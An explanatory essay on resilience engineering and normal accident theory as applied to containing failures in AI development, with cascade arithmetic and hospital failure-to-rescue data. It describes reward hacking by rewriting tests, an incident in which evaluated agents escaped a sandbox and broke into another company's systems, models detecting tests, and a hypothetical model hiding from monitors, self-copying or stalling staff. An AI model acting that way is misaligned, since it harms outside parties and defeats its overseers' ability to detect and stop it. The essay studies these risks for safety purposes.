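# Resilience engineering in AI development: keeping accidents from escalating

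## What resilience engineering means in AI development

Resilience engineering is a branch of safety research that studies how people and organisations cope when something goes wrong, especially when nobody planned for it. Its researchers have worked on aviation, hospitals, power plants and space mission control. Some researchers now want AI developers to adopt its methods, because these companies have failures all the time and cannot expect to prevent every one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats some incidents with the most capable AI systems as expected, even with safeguards in place.

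Whether a failure stays small can depend on whether the developer has a good saved copy of the model and how soon someone checks it. Suppose that a training run crashes at night. If it restarts from a good saved copy, the developer loses a few hours of computing. If the crash also damaged the saved copy, the situation looks the same on the first morning, but the developer may lose the model if nobody checks for three weeks.

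### The basic terms

A kitchen example is enough to define the terms. Someone puts a pan of oil on a lit stove to fry chips, then leaves the room to answer the door.

A pan of hot oil left unwatched on the stove is a hazard. The *STPA Handbook*, a 2018 manual on hazard analysis by Nancy Leveson and John Thomas, defines a hazard as a state of the system that will lead to a loss if the surrounding conditions are bad enough. Hot oil alone does not qualify because frying requires it, and Leveson and Thomas exclude "aircraft in flight" from their list of hazards for the same reason. If the cook comes back, finds the oil smoking and turns off the heat, that is a near miss, an unintended event that could have caused harm but did not. If the oil catches fire and ruins the stove, that is an accident, an unintended event that causes harm or loss. Leveson and Thomas count a failed mission or a leak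 of sensitive information as a loss, along with injury and damage. This suits AI development, where stolen passwords are more likely than physical injuries.

Escalation happens when one failure leads to further or worse failures. For example, a fire in a pan of oil may spread to the curtains and then to the flat upstairs. Escalation that spreads from one part of a system to the next like this is called a cascade. The cook can also escalate the fire by throwing water on the burning oil.

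Robustness is the ability to withstand trouble that the designers expected. A stove that cuts out above a set temperature is robust against forgetful cooks. Resilience is the ability to notice, absorb and recover from failures, including ones nobody foresaw. A cook shows resilience by smothering a pan fire with a baking tray when the lid is in the dishwasher. *Resilience is a Verb* (Woods, 2018) draws on earlier work on complex systems to argue that tuning a system against expected shocks tends to leave it fragile to others. For example, a household that trusts the automatic cut-out may stop keeping a lid by the stove.

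Usage of these terms varies widely in other sources. In the OECD's *Name it to tame it*, an "AI incident" involves actual harm, while an "AI hazard" is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. The OECD's hazards therefore include much of what a safety engineer would call a near miss. Herrera (2016), in *Resilience Engineering and Indicators of Resilience*, cites a literature review that found more than 300 definitions of resilience.

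### Where the field came from

In October 2004 fourteen safety researchers met in Söderköping, Sweden, for the first symposium on resilience engineering. Erik Hollnagel, David Woods and Nancy Leveson edited the book that followed in 2006. In its prologue, *Resilience Engineering Concepts*, Woods and Hollnagel objected that hindsight dominated safety work. They said that after a company suffers a loss, its safety effort goes into stopping that event from happening again.

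The established alternative to hindsight is to list the known hazards in advance and add a control for each. In *Safety-III*, Leveson (2026) illustrates the order of preference for controls with the tubes that carry drugs, oxygen and food to hospital patients. The best control is to make connectors that cannot fit the wrong tube, which eliminates the hazard. Failing that, a hospital can adopt procedures that make wrong connections rarer. As a last resort, it can set up a way to detect a wrong connection and reverse it before the patient is harmed.

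Risk analysts put numbers on such a list. In the standard formula, which Paglioni, Troxell and colleagues (2026), in *Developing a Quantitative Resiliency Approach*, set out, the risk of a system is

risk = Σ C(sᵢ) × Pr(sᵢ)

where each sᵢ is one accident scenario, Pr(sᵢ) its probability and C(sᵢ) the size of its consequences. Prevention lowers the probabilities, and stopping escalation lowers the consequences. But the sum runs only over scenarios that somebody has thought of, and resilience engineers worry mostly about the rest.

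Resilience engineering relies heavily on people. Woods argues that plans, procedures and automation never cover everything that happens, and that systems keep working because staff quietly fill the gaps. He adds that organisations often misread this, so after a surprise managers blame someone for departing from the plan and tighten the rules, which discourages the initiative that the next surprise will require. Baxter, in *Resilience Engineering*, illustrates the change of focus with a failure rate of one in 10,000. Resilience engineers want to know how people made the other 9,999 cases go right, as well as studying the one failure, as older safety engineering did.

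Leveson has since become one of the sharpest critics of this approach. She argues that engineers have always tried to prevent accidents before they happen, and that Hollnagel caricatures the tradition as merely reactive. The blog post *safe by design* (2020) traces the disagreement to dependence on human improvisation, which resilience engineers think is inevitable and Leveson thinks is a sign that a system's designers have not finished their job. Leveson seems to be right about the history. Hospitals, for example, sterilise instruments to prevent outbreaks. But this does not settle what to do about scenarios that nobody has anticipated, a problem that the sociologist Charles Perrow had already raised with his theory that some complex systems will have accidents whatever their operators do.

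### The four abilities

Hollnagel defines resilience as an organisation's ability to adjust how it works before, during and after a disturbance, so that it can keep required operations going in both expected and unexpected conditions. He divides this into four abilities: responding, monitoring, anticipating and learning. Software failures illustrate each reasonably well. In *Learning From Lessons Learned*, Sillito and Pope (2024) analysed 13 published incident reports from companies such as GitHub, Cloudflare and Slack, and interviewed seven practitioners.

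Responding means having people and resources ready to act, whether or not they have rehearsed the event. In one of the 13 cases, several engineers reviewed the configuration changes that had set off the failure, dismissed them as irrelevant, and decided against rolling back to the earlier version. They later conceded that rolling back is usually the right decision, and called this "less a lesson learned than a maxim ignored".

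Monitoring means watching both the organisation's own performance and its surroundings for signs of near-term trouble. In one case, a single change cascaded across several systems because they all relied on the same cluster of machines. The team first learned of the problem from downstream failures because none of its measurements showed the main cause.

Anticipating means looking further ahead, for threats that have not yet produced any signs. One company had automated its routine operations so thoroughly that when the automation failed, staff struggled to restore the service by hand. Its engineers concluded that automation had eroded their knowledge. An AI developer that hands more and more of its operations to its own models could have the same problem.

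Learning means turning experience, good and bad, into changes. Teams usually do this through a post-mortem, a written account of an accident, its causes and the changes that follow. Sillito and Pope found 50 lessons in the 13 reports, only 29 of which came with a planned action. Some of the missing actions may be in other documents. Still, they also recall a team that had formally recorded the lesson "configuration is code" and then argued over lunch about what it meant, while configuration changes kept causing failures.

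Hollnagel (2010), in a set of lecture slides, does not consider a system resilient if it lacks any of the four, however good it is at the others. A smoke alarm in an empty house, for example, can detect a fire, but nobody is there to respond. Woods's list differs slightly and adds synchronising, which means keeping different teams in step with each other and with the pace of events.

Resilience is difficult to measure. In the chapter *RAG*, Hollnagel argues that counting accidents cannot measure it, because resilience is something an organisation does rather than something it has. His Resilience Analysis Grid is a set of questions about each ability. Herrera, who is sympathetic to the field, says such tools are at an early stage. They assess an organisation's potential to cope, which may not match how it copes in a real incident, so a developer with a good score and no accidents may only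 have been lucky.

### From data to release

An AI developer's work passes through several stages, and each has its own ways of failing.

AI developers start by gathering text, code and images, much of it from the internet, and filtering out duplicates and unwanted material. A typical failure is that the filter misses the answers to a test the developer will later use to evaluate the model, so the model scores better than it should. Because developers reuse datasets, the next model's scores may be inflated too, and managers may rely on these scores when they decide what is safe to release.

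In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text, over weeks or months, on thousands of chips that work in step. Such a system is tightly coupled, which means that a failure in one part quickly reaches the others and leaves little time to step in. When a chip stops, the whole run may stop, and engineers restart it from a checkpoint, a saved state of the run. A chip that keeps running but returns wrong numbers is a bigger problem, because its errors can enter the model and then the checkpoints, and restarting from a checkpoint may then restore the errors too. If nobody notices them, every later version of the model starts from the damaged one.

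In reinforcement learning, the next stage, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. This is part of post-training, the refinement of a model after its initial training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing share of recent progress to post-training techniques. The typical failure is a wrong reward. For example, a grader that gives credit whenever a program passes its tests will also give credit to a model that rewrites the tests. This behaviour is known as reward hacking, and OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes it as a common problem in training and evaluations. A model that learns it can repeat it in other tasks, and a later model can learn it too if staff train that model on the first one's output.

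Before release, staff evaluate the model, often as an agent, which is a model that carries out tasks by taking actions with software tools. They run it in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment meant to contain its actions. To measure what its models can do, OpenAI tests them without some of the safeguards that customers' versions have, so safety during testing depends heavily on the sandbox. An agent can escape, for example through a service that the sandbox shares with the rest of the company. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped this way and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. They also entered other outside systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). An evaluation can also fail without anyone noticing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models now more often distinguish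 a test from real use, and when they do, good behaviour in the test is weaker evidence of how they will behave afterwards.

Many developers use a new model internally before releasing it to the public. During internal use, an agent may work on real files with an employee's permissions. If asked to tidy up one project, it might delete something other teams depend on. The damage can extend to shared infrastructure, including the code that trains the next model.

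Once the developer releases a model, a faulty version can reach all its customers, and other companies' products that run on it, within hours. Paglioni and colleagues cite the 2024 CrowdStrike outages, in which a security company's faulty update crashed computers around the world, as evidence of how far a fault can travel between connected systems. Rolling back to an earlier version stops further harm, but it cannot undo the effects of advice that users have already followed or remove copies of the model that the public has downloaded.

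Failures in the early stages seem to spread slowly and out of sight, mainly into later models. From the sandbox stage onwards, they can spread through live connections to other people's systems, which may leave little time to intervene.

### Safety and availability

Keeping failures small is a different aim from keeping a service online. Availability is the share of time a service responds to its users. Web companies watch it closely, and Woods calls their operations teams a natural laboratory for studying resilience, so much of what researchers have learned from software concerns outages. That knowledge only partly carries over to AI development, because a chatbot that answers every question has perfect availability even if it gives some users dangerous medical advice.

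Leveson makes the same point about reliability with a gun, which fires as reliably in a crowded mall as in an empty desert. She writes that most major accidents happen while the system is operating with high reliability. The July 2026 accident fits this description. OpenAI's agents ran code on another company's production servers, but OpenAI reported no effect on the availability of its own products.

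Hollnagel's definition needs care here because it centres on keeping up required operations. For an AI developer, the right response is sometimes to stop an operation, for example by pausing a training run or disconnecting a server that a dozen teams need. Stopping lowers availability but may keep the failure small.

Developers already combine several kinds of safeguard to keep accidents from escalating. The *International AI Safety Report*'s Second Key Update (2025) describes defence in depth, a strategy of layering safeguards across training, deployment and later monitoring so that the failure of any one does less damage. Monitoring means that people or software watch training runs, agents and services for signs that something has gone wrong. Redundancy means having more than one component or check that can do the same job. Its main weakness is common-cause failure, in which several supposedly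 independent safeguards fail for the same reason. Containment limits what a failing system can reach or affect, for example by running an agent in a sandbox. Organisational practice covers who answers an alert at night, whether that person has stop authority (the recognised right to halt work), and whether anyone carries out the changes recommended in the last post-mortem.

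## The argument for limiting escalation, and the case against it

### Normal accident theory

In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and over half of the reactor's core melted. Charles Perrow's study of the accident led to his theory of unavoidable accidents, which he called normal accident theory and summarised in an encyclopedia article, *Accidents, Normal*.

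Perrow begins with the fact that designs, equipment, procedures, operators and supplies all fail sometimes. Engineers add safeguards such as alarms and spare parts, which deal with most single failures. Perrow is interested in accidents where two or more small failures combine in a way that no designer or trainer expected. The accident at Three Mile Island involved four failures. Three of them had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. Perrow thinks the operators could easily have handled any one of them alone, but the combination produced readings that were correct and yet misleading, and the operators made things worse by following their training. The whole core might have melted if someone who arrived about two hours into the accident had not seen what was wrong.

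Perrow identifies two properties that make a system prone to such accidents. One is complex interaction, where parts affect each other in ways that operators do not expect or cannot see. For example, if a chemical plant uses waste heat from one process to warm another, a fault in the first can cause a puzzling temperature in the second. On an assembly line, by contrast, the effects of a stoppage are easy to follow. The other property is tight coupling, whose signs include steps that cannot wait, a fixed order of work, and little slack in supplies or staff.

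A system can be complex or tightly coupled without being both. A dam is tightly coupled, because the rest may follow when one part gives way, but it is simple enough that people understand why. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a colleague can take over an absent teacher's class and a dean can withdraw a bad decision. Nuclear plants have both properties, so during an accident their operators are confused and short of time. Perrow calls such accidents "normal" because they come from the way the system is built, even if they are very rare. *Perrow's 'System Accidents'*, a commentary on an aviation case, objects to his wording because complexity and coupling do not produce an accident unless something goes wrong first.

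Perrow argues that adding a safeguard can backfire, because it is one more part that can fail or interact with the others. His critics accept this. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, give the example of the Fermi reactor in Michigan, where engineers had installed a piece of zirconium as an extra safety feature. In 1966 it broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. Safeguards can also lead people to run the system harder.

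Changing who is in charge does not solve the problem either. A tightly coupled system needs central control, because there is no time to consult and only the people at the top can see the whole system. But a complex system needs staff on site who can work out what an unusual combination of faults means. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) describes a trade-off in which decentralising a system loosens its coupling but makes it more complex, and centralising does the reverse.

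Perrow himself wanted society to abandon some of the systems that could kill hundreds of people at once, and to shrink others or redesign them with simpler, looser connections.

### The argument applied to AI

Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), in *Viewpoint*, placed AI on Perrow's chart as already highly complex but not yet tightly coupled. Older translation software worked in separate steps, and developers could check for errors after each one, but a single neural network now does the whole job without those checks. They did not consider AI tightly coupled because few systems fed one model's output into another. They expected this to change, and it has, now that developers run agents in teams. *Looking Forward* (2025) describes how one agent's error can spread through the agents that depend on it and disrupt the whole system. Its proposed remedy includes more redundancy, which Perrow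 distrusted.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns that anyone applying Perrow's theory to a particular AI deployment must first say which interactions matter. A training run resembles the dam when a chip stops, because everything halts and engineers can usually find out why, but it is more like the reactor when a chip keeps running and returns wrong numbers. An agent with live access to shared systems probably fits the theory best, since it can act quickly and in ways its developer did not expect.

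Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside drew a practical conclusion from Perrow in their 2023 overview of catastrophic risks from AI. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Complex systems have accidents that nobody can fully foresee, so the organisations that run them cannot prevent every one.
2. Deep learning systems are less well understood than nuclear reactors, and less reliable than the components other industries use.
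3. AI developers will therefore keep having accidents.
4. An accident becomes a catastrophe by spreading through the system.
5. Developers can do something about the spread, for example by keeping systems loosely coupled and planning their response in advance.
6. So developers should not aim only to eliminate accidents. They should also make sure that accidents do not grow into catastrophes.

They cite KataGo as evidence that flaws can stay hidden, because the program played Go far better than people before researchers found a weakness that let amateurs beat it consistently. They still want developers to show that a model will be safe before training it, and they recommend releasing models in stages so that problems appear while few people are exposed.

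Some of their examples do not support the claim that accidents are unavoidable. They cite the Challenger space shuttle and the Chernobyl reactor, but Perrow excludes both from his theory because designers, managers and workers made large, avoidable mistakes in each case. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) go further in *Unsafe at any AUC*, arguing that in disasters such as Chernobyl, Bhopal and even Three Mile Island, people knew about the hazards beforehand and did not act on them.

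This weakens the argument less than it might seem to, because a developer still has to deal with an accident it could have prevented. Perrow says that ordinary, preventable accidents vastly outnumber the ones his theory describes, and he blames many of the preventable ones on pressure to produce, which AI developers also face.

The claim that accidents become catastrophes by spreading is more doubtful, because some failures could be catastrophic from the start. The argument also doesn't establish how to divide effort between preventing failures and containing them, but some arithmetic can help with that.

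### The arithmetic of escalation

Suppose that a developer has 1,000 failures a year, and that one in 1,000 escalates into a severe accident. Then

severe accidents per year = initial failures per year × chance that one escalates = 1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1

Halving either number halves the result. *Defense in depth*, a wiki entry, applies this reasoning to human extinction. If the chances of getting past each layer of defence multiply, halving any one of them halves the total risk, however small that chance already was. The entry summarises *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, by Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, which distinguishes preventing a catastrophe, responding before it becomes global, and surviving it if it does. But prevention has an extra benefit for a developer, because it also avoids the damage from failures that would have stayed small.

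A low rate of escalation may be due to luck. In 1984 a gas leak from a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. According to Perrow, the US government later counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years that could have been as bad. None was, because the other conditions for a disaster were missing, such as an unfavourable wind or a crowded neighbourhood with no warning. If each release had a 16% chance of becoming another Bhopal, there would still be about a 5% chance of getting through all 17 without a disaster (0.84^17 ≈ 0.05), so the record alone cannot rule out a risk that high.

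The chance of escalation depends on how readily one failure causes others. Dobson, Wierzbicki and colleagues (2006), in *An estimator of propagation of cascading failure*, studied this in power grids, where engineers had traditionally concentrated on the failures that start a blackout. They used a branching process, a model that scientists also apply to epidemics. Each failure triggers m others on average, each of those triggers m more, and so on. Counting the first failure, the expected total is

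1 + m + m² + m³ + … = 1/(1 − m), if m is below 1

The total rises steeply as m approaches 1:

| Failures that each failure triggers (m) | Expected total | Expected total after cutting m by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 9 |

When m is 1 or more, the expected total has no finite limit, though some cascades still die out by chance. At m = 1.2, about seven in ten do, assuming the Poisson distribution that Dobson and colleagues use. The rest keep growing until nothing is left to fail.

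These figures give a rough guide to where effort should go. To halve total failures through prevention, a developer has to halve the number of initial failures. If m is 0.9, it can get the same result by cutting m to 0.8, a reduction of only a ninth. If m is 0.5, it would have to stop all failures from spreading. Below 0.5, limiting spread cannot halve the total, because more than half of the failures are initial ones.

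Averages can also mislead. At m = 0.9, about four in ten failures trigger no others, and fewer than one in fifty grow into a cascade of a hundred or more. A developer in this position would mostly see harmless failures and might conclude that its systems contain them well.

The formula assumes that each failure triggers others independently, so it does not cover common-cause failure. It also assumes that the system is too large to run out of parts, but real cascades do stop. Dobson and colleagues note that blackouts in the western United States in 1996 levelled off after a little over 30 high-voltage lines had failed, and the August 2003 blackout after several hundred. The formula counts all failures equally, although one leaked password may matter more than 50 crashed jobs. Finally, it assumes that m stays the same throughout the cascade.

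That last assumption was wrong for a real power grid. Dobson and Carreras (2010), in *Number and propagation of line outages in cascading events*, analysed 8,864 power-line outages that a North American utility had recorded over ten years. They counted a new cascade after any gap of more than an hour and a new stage after any gap of more than a minute. The first stages contained 6,254 outages, the second stages 1,143 and the third stages 434. On average, each first-stage outage led to 0.18 second-stage outages, and each of those led to 0.38 third-stage outages. The average kept rising in later stages and levelled off at about 0.75. It probably rose because each lost line puts more load on the lines that remain.

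On average, each outage led to only 0.29 others, and seven in ten outages were initial ones. A utility that cared only about the number of outages should therefore concentrate on prevention. But long cascades are the ones that can black out a region, and Dobson and Carreras found that reducing the spread in the earliest stages helped most against them. If AI systems behave similarly, a developer's safeguards should act on the first or second failure, before the system is under strain.

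A developer could estimate its own m by recording which failures caused which. This takes far less data than counting disasters. In simulations by Dobson and colleagues, 20 cascades were enough to estimate m with a typical error of at most about 0.13, whereas estimating the chance of a large blackout directly can take 1,000 to 10,000 blackouts. But an error that large matters a lot near the threshold. A developer whose true m is 0.9 could easily measure 0.8, which implies an expected total of five failures, or 1.0, which implies an expected total with no limit.

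### Time to intervene

Stopping a cascade also takes time. Someone or something has to notice the failure, decide what to do and carry it out before the harm happens:

time to detect + time to decide + time to stop < time until harm

Perrow compares two dam disasters. By his figures, 3,000 people died at the Vaiont dam in Italy, where residents had no warning, but only a few died at the Teton dam in the United States, where residents had a few hours' warning.

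Suppose an agent starts deleting a shared folder and will finish in 40 seconds. An alert takes one minute to reach an engineer, who needs ten minutes to decide what to do and another minute to cut off the agent's access. Even an instant decision would come too late. The developer needs either an automatic stop or a way to slow the harm down. For instance, it could keep deleted files for 30 days before erasing them, giving the engineer plenty of time to respond.

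Air traffic controllers already work this way. Dulac and colleagues point out that aircraft fly far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake before it endangers anyone. Bianchi and colleagues similarly suggest that a car that takes instructions through a language model should ask the driver to confirm an action before carrying it out. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), which deals with military automation, describes slack as time, visibility and opportunity for people to intervene, and warns that automation can remove it by speeding events up to machine pace.

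Delay also raises m. Suppose a faulty dataset contaminates one other dataset every two hours until staff withdraw it, and each contaminated dataset does the same. If staff withdraw each one after an hour, m is 0.5. If they take an hour and 48 minutes, m is 0.9, and at two hours it reaches 1. If automated jobs spread the data ten times as fast, staff would have to withdraw each dataset in less than 12 minutes to keep m below 1. A team that copes well today could therefore lose control after upgrading to faster tools, even if it makes no new kind of mistake.

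### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, the critic of resilience engineering discussed earlier, also thinks Perrow gave up too soon. She and her co-authors credit him with identifying the right two properties. But they read him as considering only one engineering remedy, redundancy, and concluding that accidents are inevitable because redundancy adds complexity. They list other remedies, many of which make a system simpler. Engineers can replace a dangerous material with a harmless one, for example, or loosen the links between parts.

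This is a little unfair to Perrow, who also recommends loosening the links. He complains, for example, that there is no engineering reason to store spent fuel on top of a nuclear plant, and he says that separation rules and narrow routes loosened the coupling of air traffic control. So he seems to think accidents are "inevitable" only as long as a system stays complex and tightly coupled.

The remaining disagreement is mostly about cost. Dulac and colleagues believe that simpler designs can usually achieve the same basic goals. Perrow expects redesign to be massive and inefficient, and notes that American utilities chose high-output reactors over a Canadian design that was reportedly safer but much less efficient. AI developers may well make the same choice, since competition makes it hard to balance caution against performance, as Maas (2018) observes in *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'*.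 Leveson may be right that engineers could build simpler systems even if, as Perrow expects, companies won't pay for them.

Leveson's distinction between reliability and safety raises a different problem for the argument, because an accident can happen when nothing has failed. As the Mars Polar Lander descended in 1999, its legs unfolded and produced a brief false signal. The software treated the signal as a landing and switched off the engines, and the spacecraft crashed. Dulac and colleagues stress that both the legs and the software did what their designers had specified.

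An accident can happen without an initial failure, so counting failures would miss it, and so would an alarm for broken parts. Reward hacking can be such an accident, because the grader may work exactly as its designers specified. Monitoring has to cover harmful states of the whole system as well as faults in its parts.

### Removing the hazard

Engineers call removing a hazard, rather than containing it, inherently safe design. Kroll and colleagues say that AI researchers neglect this approach. In their view, most work on AI safety tries to improve the model or adds filters around it, when a better design might make those controls unnecessary.

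In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe (2022) discusses the death of a Tesla driver in Florida in 2016, when the car's Autopilot feature failed to brake for a truck crossing the highway. According to Dobbe, engineers can either make sure the vision system detects crossing trucks or restrict its use to situations where its errors cannot cause a crash. The second approach does not need a better model.

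An AI developer can often do the same. If a test does not need internet access, the developer can run it on machines with no connection. If an agent only has to suggest how to tidy a folder, it can work on a copy. These measures take little effort, and they work even if every alarm fails.

These measures have limits, however, because part of the danger comes from what makes an AI system useful. A developer that wants to know whether a model can break into computers has to let it try somewhere. An agent that cannot change any files is not much use to a programmer.

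The best reason to invest in limiting escalation is that developers cannot remove hazards they do not know about. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that it is hard to establish AI's risks before people use it. They therefore want governments to prepare for harm in ways that do not depend on predicting it, such as early warning systems and rules for reporting accidents. Dulac and colleagues, who are critics of Perrow, similarly concede that a shipbuilder can provide lifeboats without predicting every cause of sinking.

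The two approaches also overlap. Loosening the links between systems removes a route by which harm could spread, so it counts as both safe design and containment. A developer that does this first will have fewer emergencies for its staff to handle.

### Complacency

People who trust a backup may take less care. The night before the Challenger launch in January 1986, engineers warned that the cold could stop the O-rings, the rubber seals in the rockets, from working. NASA launched anyway, and all seven astronauts died. Dulac and colleagues say that managers relied partly on a second O-ring behind the first, but the first ring's failure led to the second's.

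Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, describe a slower kind of complacency. Space shuttles had flown with eroded O-rings before the Challenger disaster. Each safe return made the next launch easier to approve, until engineers who wanted to wait had to prove that flying was unsafe. Barkett and colleagues think AI developers now treat uneventful releases as proof of safety in much the same way. A developer that recovers well from failures would have many such reassuring experiences.

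This is plausible, but their evidence doesn't show how large the effect is. They studied three disasters, which they chose because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and they acknowledge that these cases cannot show how often complacency ends in disaster. By the earlier arithmetic, if better recovery halves the chance that a failure escalates, carelessness would have to double the number of failures to cancel the reduction in severe accidents.

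Prevention can breed complacency, just as recovery can. Perrow mentions a chemical plant in West Virginia that passed a safety inspection shortly before it leaked gas and sent about 100 people to hospital. Inspectors returned after the leak and decided that an accident had been waiting to happen.

Safeguards that use AI may add another difficulty, because staff may trust them without understanding how they fail. *SoK* (2026), a review of AI in critical infrastructure, lists an open research question about when protective AI systems make cascades worse.

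Barkett and colleagues suggest treating past success as a precedent rather than proof, and investigating strange model behaviour even when it did no harm. A developer could apply this to its own near misses. If an engineer stops a runaway agent with a minute to spare, the developer should investigate why the agent got that far, as well as praise the engineer.

### Failures that allow no recovery

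The most serious objection is that some failures leave nobody able to recover. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that the aviation, drug and nuclear industries test so heavily because their failures can be severe and irreversible, whereas many AI developers have inherited the habits of consumer software, where failures are mostly inconvenient. Some AI failures are already irreversible, such as the theft and publication of a model.

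Averages are a poor guide to irreversible failures. Suppose that a developer has 1,000 failures a year and that one in 10,000 escalates into an irreversible disaster. That is an average of one disaster every ten years, and the chance of at least one within a decade is about 63%. Halving the chance of escalation lowers this to 39%. That would be an excellent result if the failures were outages, but it is still far too high for irreversible disasters, and the developer cannot use the first one to learn how to avoid the second.

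A very capable AI system might also interfere with the recovery itself. Unlike a failed power line, a model that pursued its own goals might hide its actions from monitors, copy itself elsewhere or persuade staff to wait. Each of these would lengthen the time to detect, decide or stop, and the model could choose a moment when all the safeguards were weak. The branching calculation would then be of little use, because it treats failures as random.

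Narayanan and Kapoor think this worry is based on a mistaken view of how organisations adopt technology. They argue that a system would have to prove reliable in less important decisions long before anyone gave it power over important ones, and that a system that took its instructions too literally would fail at that stage. They regard deception as an engineering problem and expect AI to help detect it.

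This is a reasonable account of how a careful bank or hospital would behave, but it is less convincing for AI developers, who handle the newest models before anyone else. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents were still under evaluation when they reached another company's production servers without having been given access. The case shows that a model can reach important systems before it has passed the earlier tests, though it does not show that a model could make recovery impossible.

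Narayanan and Kapoor also admit that some measures they recommend for ordinary AI, such as encouraging open models, could make a superintelligent system harder to control. So even people who favour resilience have to decide which kind of failure to prepare for.

### When limiting escalation is enough

A developer can rely on recovery instead of prevention when recovery can fully undo the harm, when staff or automatic systems can act well before the harm occurs, and when each failure triggers far fewer than one other on average. A crashed training run with a good checkpoint meets all three conditions, and trying to eliminate such crashes would probably cost more than restarting. The same is mostly true of a failed job on a single machine, or an agent that damages a copy of some files. The developer should still check that the failures are staying small, since faster tools or more shared systems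 can increase the number of further failures each one triggers.

For many other failures, recovery can only supplement prevention. A faulty chip can corrupt the checkpoints too, so the developer needs to test its chips as well as keep older checkpoints. A wrong reward is easy to fix on the first day, but not after a later model has learned from the results. Rolling back a faulty release protects only future users.

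When an agent has live access to other people's systems, the developer should first remove any access the task does not need. The developer should then use automatic stops for the remaining access, because a person may be too slow to intervene.

Prevention has to come first when a single failure could be irreversible. Examples include the theft or publication of a dangerous model, and the training or use of a system that might be able to defeat its own safeguards. Response plans are still worth having because they may limit the damage if prevention fails. But developers should not go ahead with such a system on the grounds that they could recover from a mistake, unless they have good evidence that they could do so the first time.

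## Field studies of hospitals and other hazardous workplaces

If containing failures matters as much as the argument claims, some organisations should have far fewer disasters than others where things go wrong about as often. Hospitals are a good place to look for this pattern because surgeons repeat the same operations thousands of times and hospitals record both complications and deaths.

### Failure to rescue

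A complication is a new medical problem, such as pneumonia or heavy bleeding, that follows an operation. Researchers call a death after a complication "failure to rescue" and measure it as the share of patients with complications who die. The complication corresponds to an initial failure, and the death to the disaster that failure can become.

Ghaferi, Birkmeyer and Dimick (2009), in *Variation in hospital mortality associated with inpatient surgery*, studied 84,730 patients who had general or vascular surgery in American hospitals from 2005 to 2007. They ranked the hospitals by death rate, adjusted for how ill the patients were, and split them into five groups. The death rate was 3.5% in the lowest group and 6.9% in the highest. According to NEJM Clinician, the study covered more than 150 hospitals, and the high- and low-mortality hospitals did a similar mix of operations.

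Complications were about equally common in both groups, affecting 24.6% of patients at the high-mortality hospitals and 26.9% at the low-mortality hospitals. Major complications affected 18.2% and 16.2%, respectively. But after a major complication, 21.4% of patients died at the high-mortality hospitals, compared with 12.5% at the low-mortality hospitals.

Out of 1,000 patients at the high-mortality hospitals, 182 had a major complication and about 39 of those died. Matching the other group's complication rate would have reduced the deaths to about 35, while matching its death rate after complications would have reduced them to about 23. Better rescue would therefore have saved about four times as many lives as better prevention.

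These hospitals differed more in rescue than in prevention, perhaps because all of them had already adopted the same precautions. The comparison doesn't show that prevention is worth less in general, or why some hospitals were better at rescue. Earlier research had linked survival to nurse staffing and specialist intensive-care doctors, but a hospital with more nurses probably also has more of other resources that could affect survival.

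Luck may account for some of the gap. Ghaferi and colleagues sorted hospitals by deaths, and deaths after complications make up much of the total, so a hospital with an unlucky few years would land in the worst group and also look bad at rescue. The average hospital contributed fewer than 600 patients and perhaps 16 deaths after major complications, so chance could move some hospitals between groups. Judging from the published rates, deaths after major complications also seem to explain only a little over half of the difference in overall mortality, and the rest apparently occurred among patients with no major complication on record.

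Later studies mostly support the importance of rescue. In *Between-Hospital Variation in Failure to Rescue After Major Surgery*, Schwappach, Zwahlen and Havranek (2026) examined 41,506 Swiss patients who had a serious complication, of whom 7,310 died. After adjustment for measured risks, the odds of death were 3.1 times as high at the worst hospital as at the best. They estimated that worse-than-average hospitals accounted for 1,045 extra deaths over five years, about one in seven of all the deaths. However, hospitals that received more transferred patients tended to look worse, so some may simply have had sicker patients.

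A Japanese study of injured patients is less favourable to the argument. Abe, Komori and colleagues (2020), in *Trauma complications and in-hospital mortality*, found that high-mortality hospitals had both more complications and more deaths following complications.

| Patients | Measure | Low-mortality hospitals | High-mortality hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| US surgery (Ghaferi and colleagues) | Had a major complication | 16.2% | 18.2% |
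| US surgery | Died after a major complication | 12.5% | 21.4% |
| Japanese trauma (Abe and colleagues) | Had any complication | 11.2% | 14.2% |
| Japanese trauma | Died after any complication | 7.4% | 13.6% |

Even in Japan, hospitals differed more in rescue than in complication rates. Complications were about a quarter more common at the high-mortality hospitals, and patients who had one were nearly twice as likely to die. But patients without complications were also nearly twice as likely to die there, which suggests that these hospitals gave worse care generally.

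The studies are hard to compare because they count different things. *Failure-to-rescue in surgical practice* (Varrella, Benzoni and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 131 different complications that researchers used to define failure to rescue across 295 studies.

### Trials of earlier rescue

Trials have tested whether hospitals that try to rescue more patients actually do so, with mixed results.

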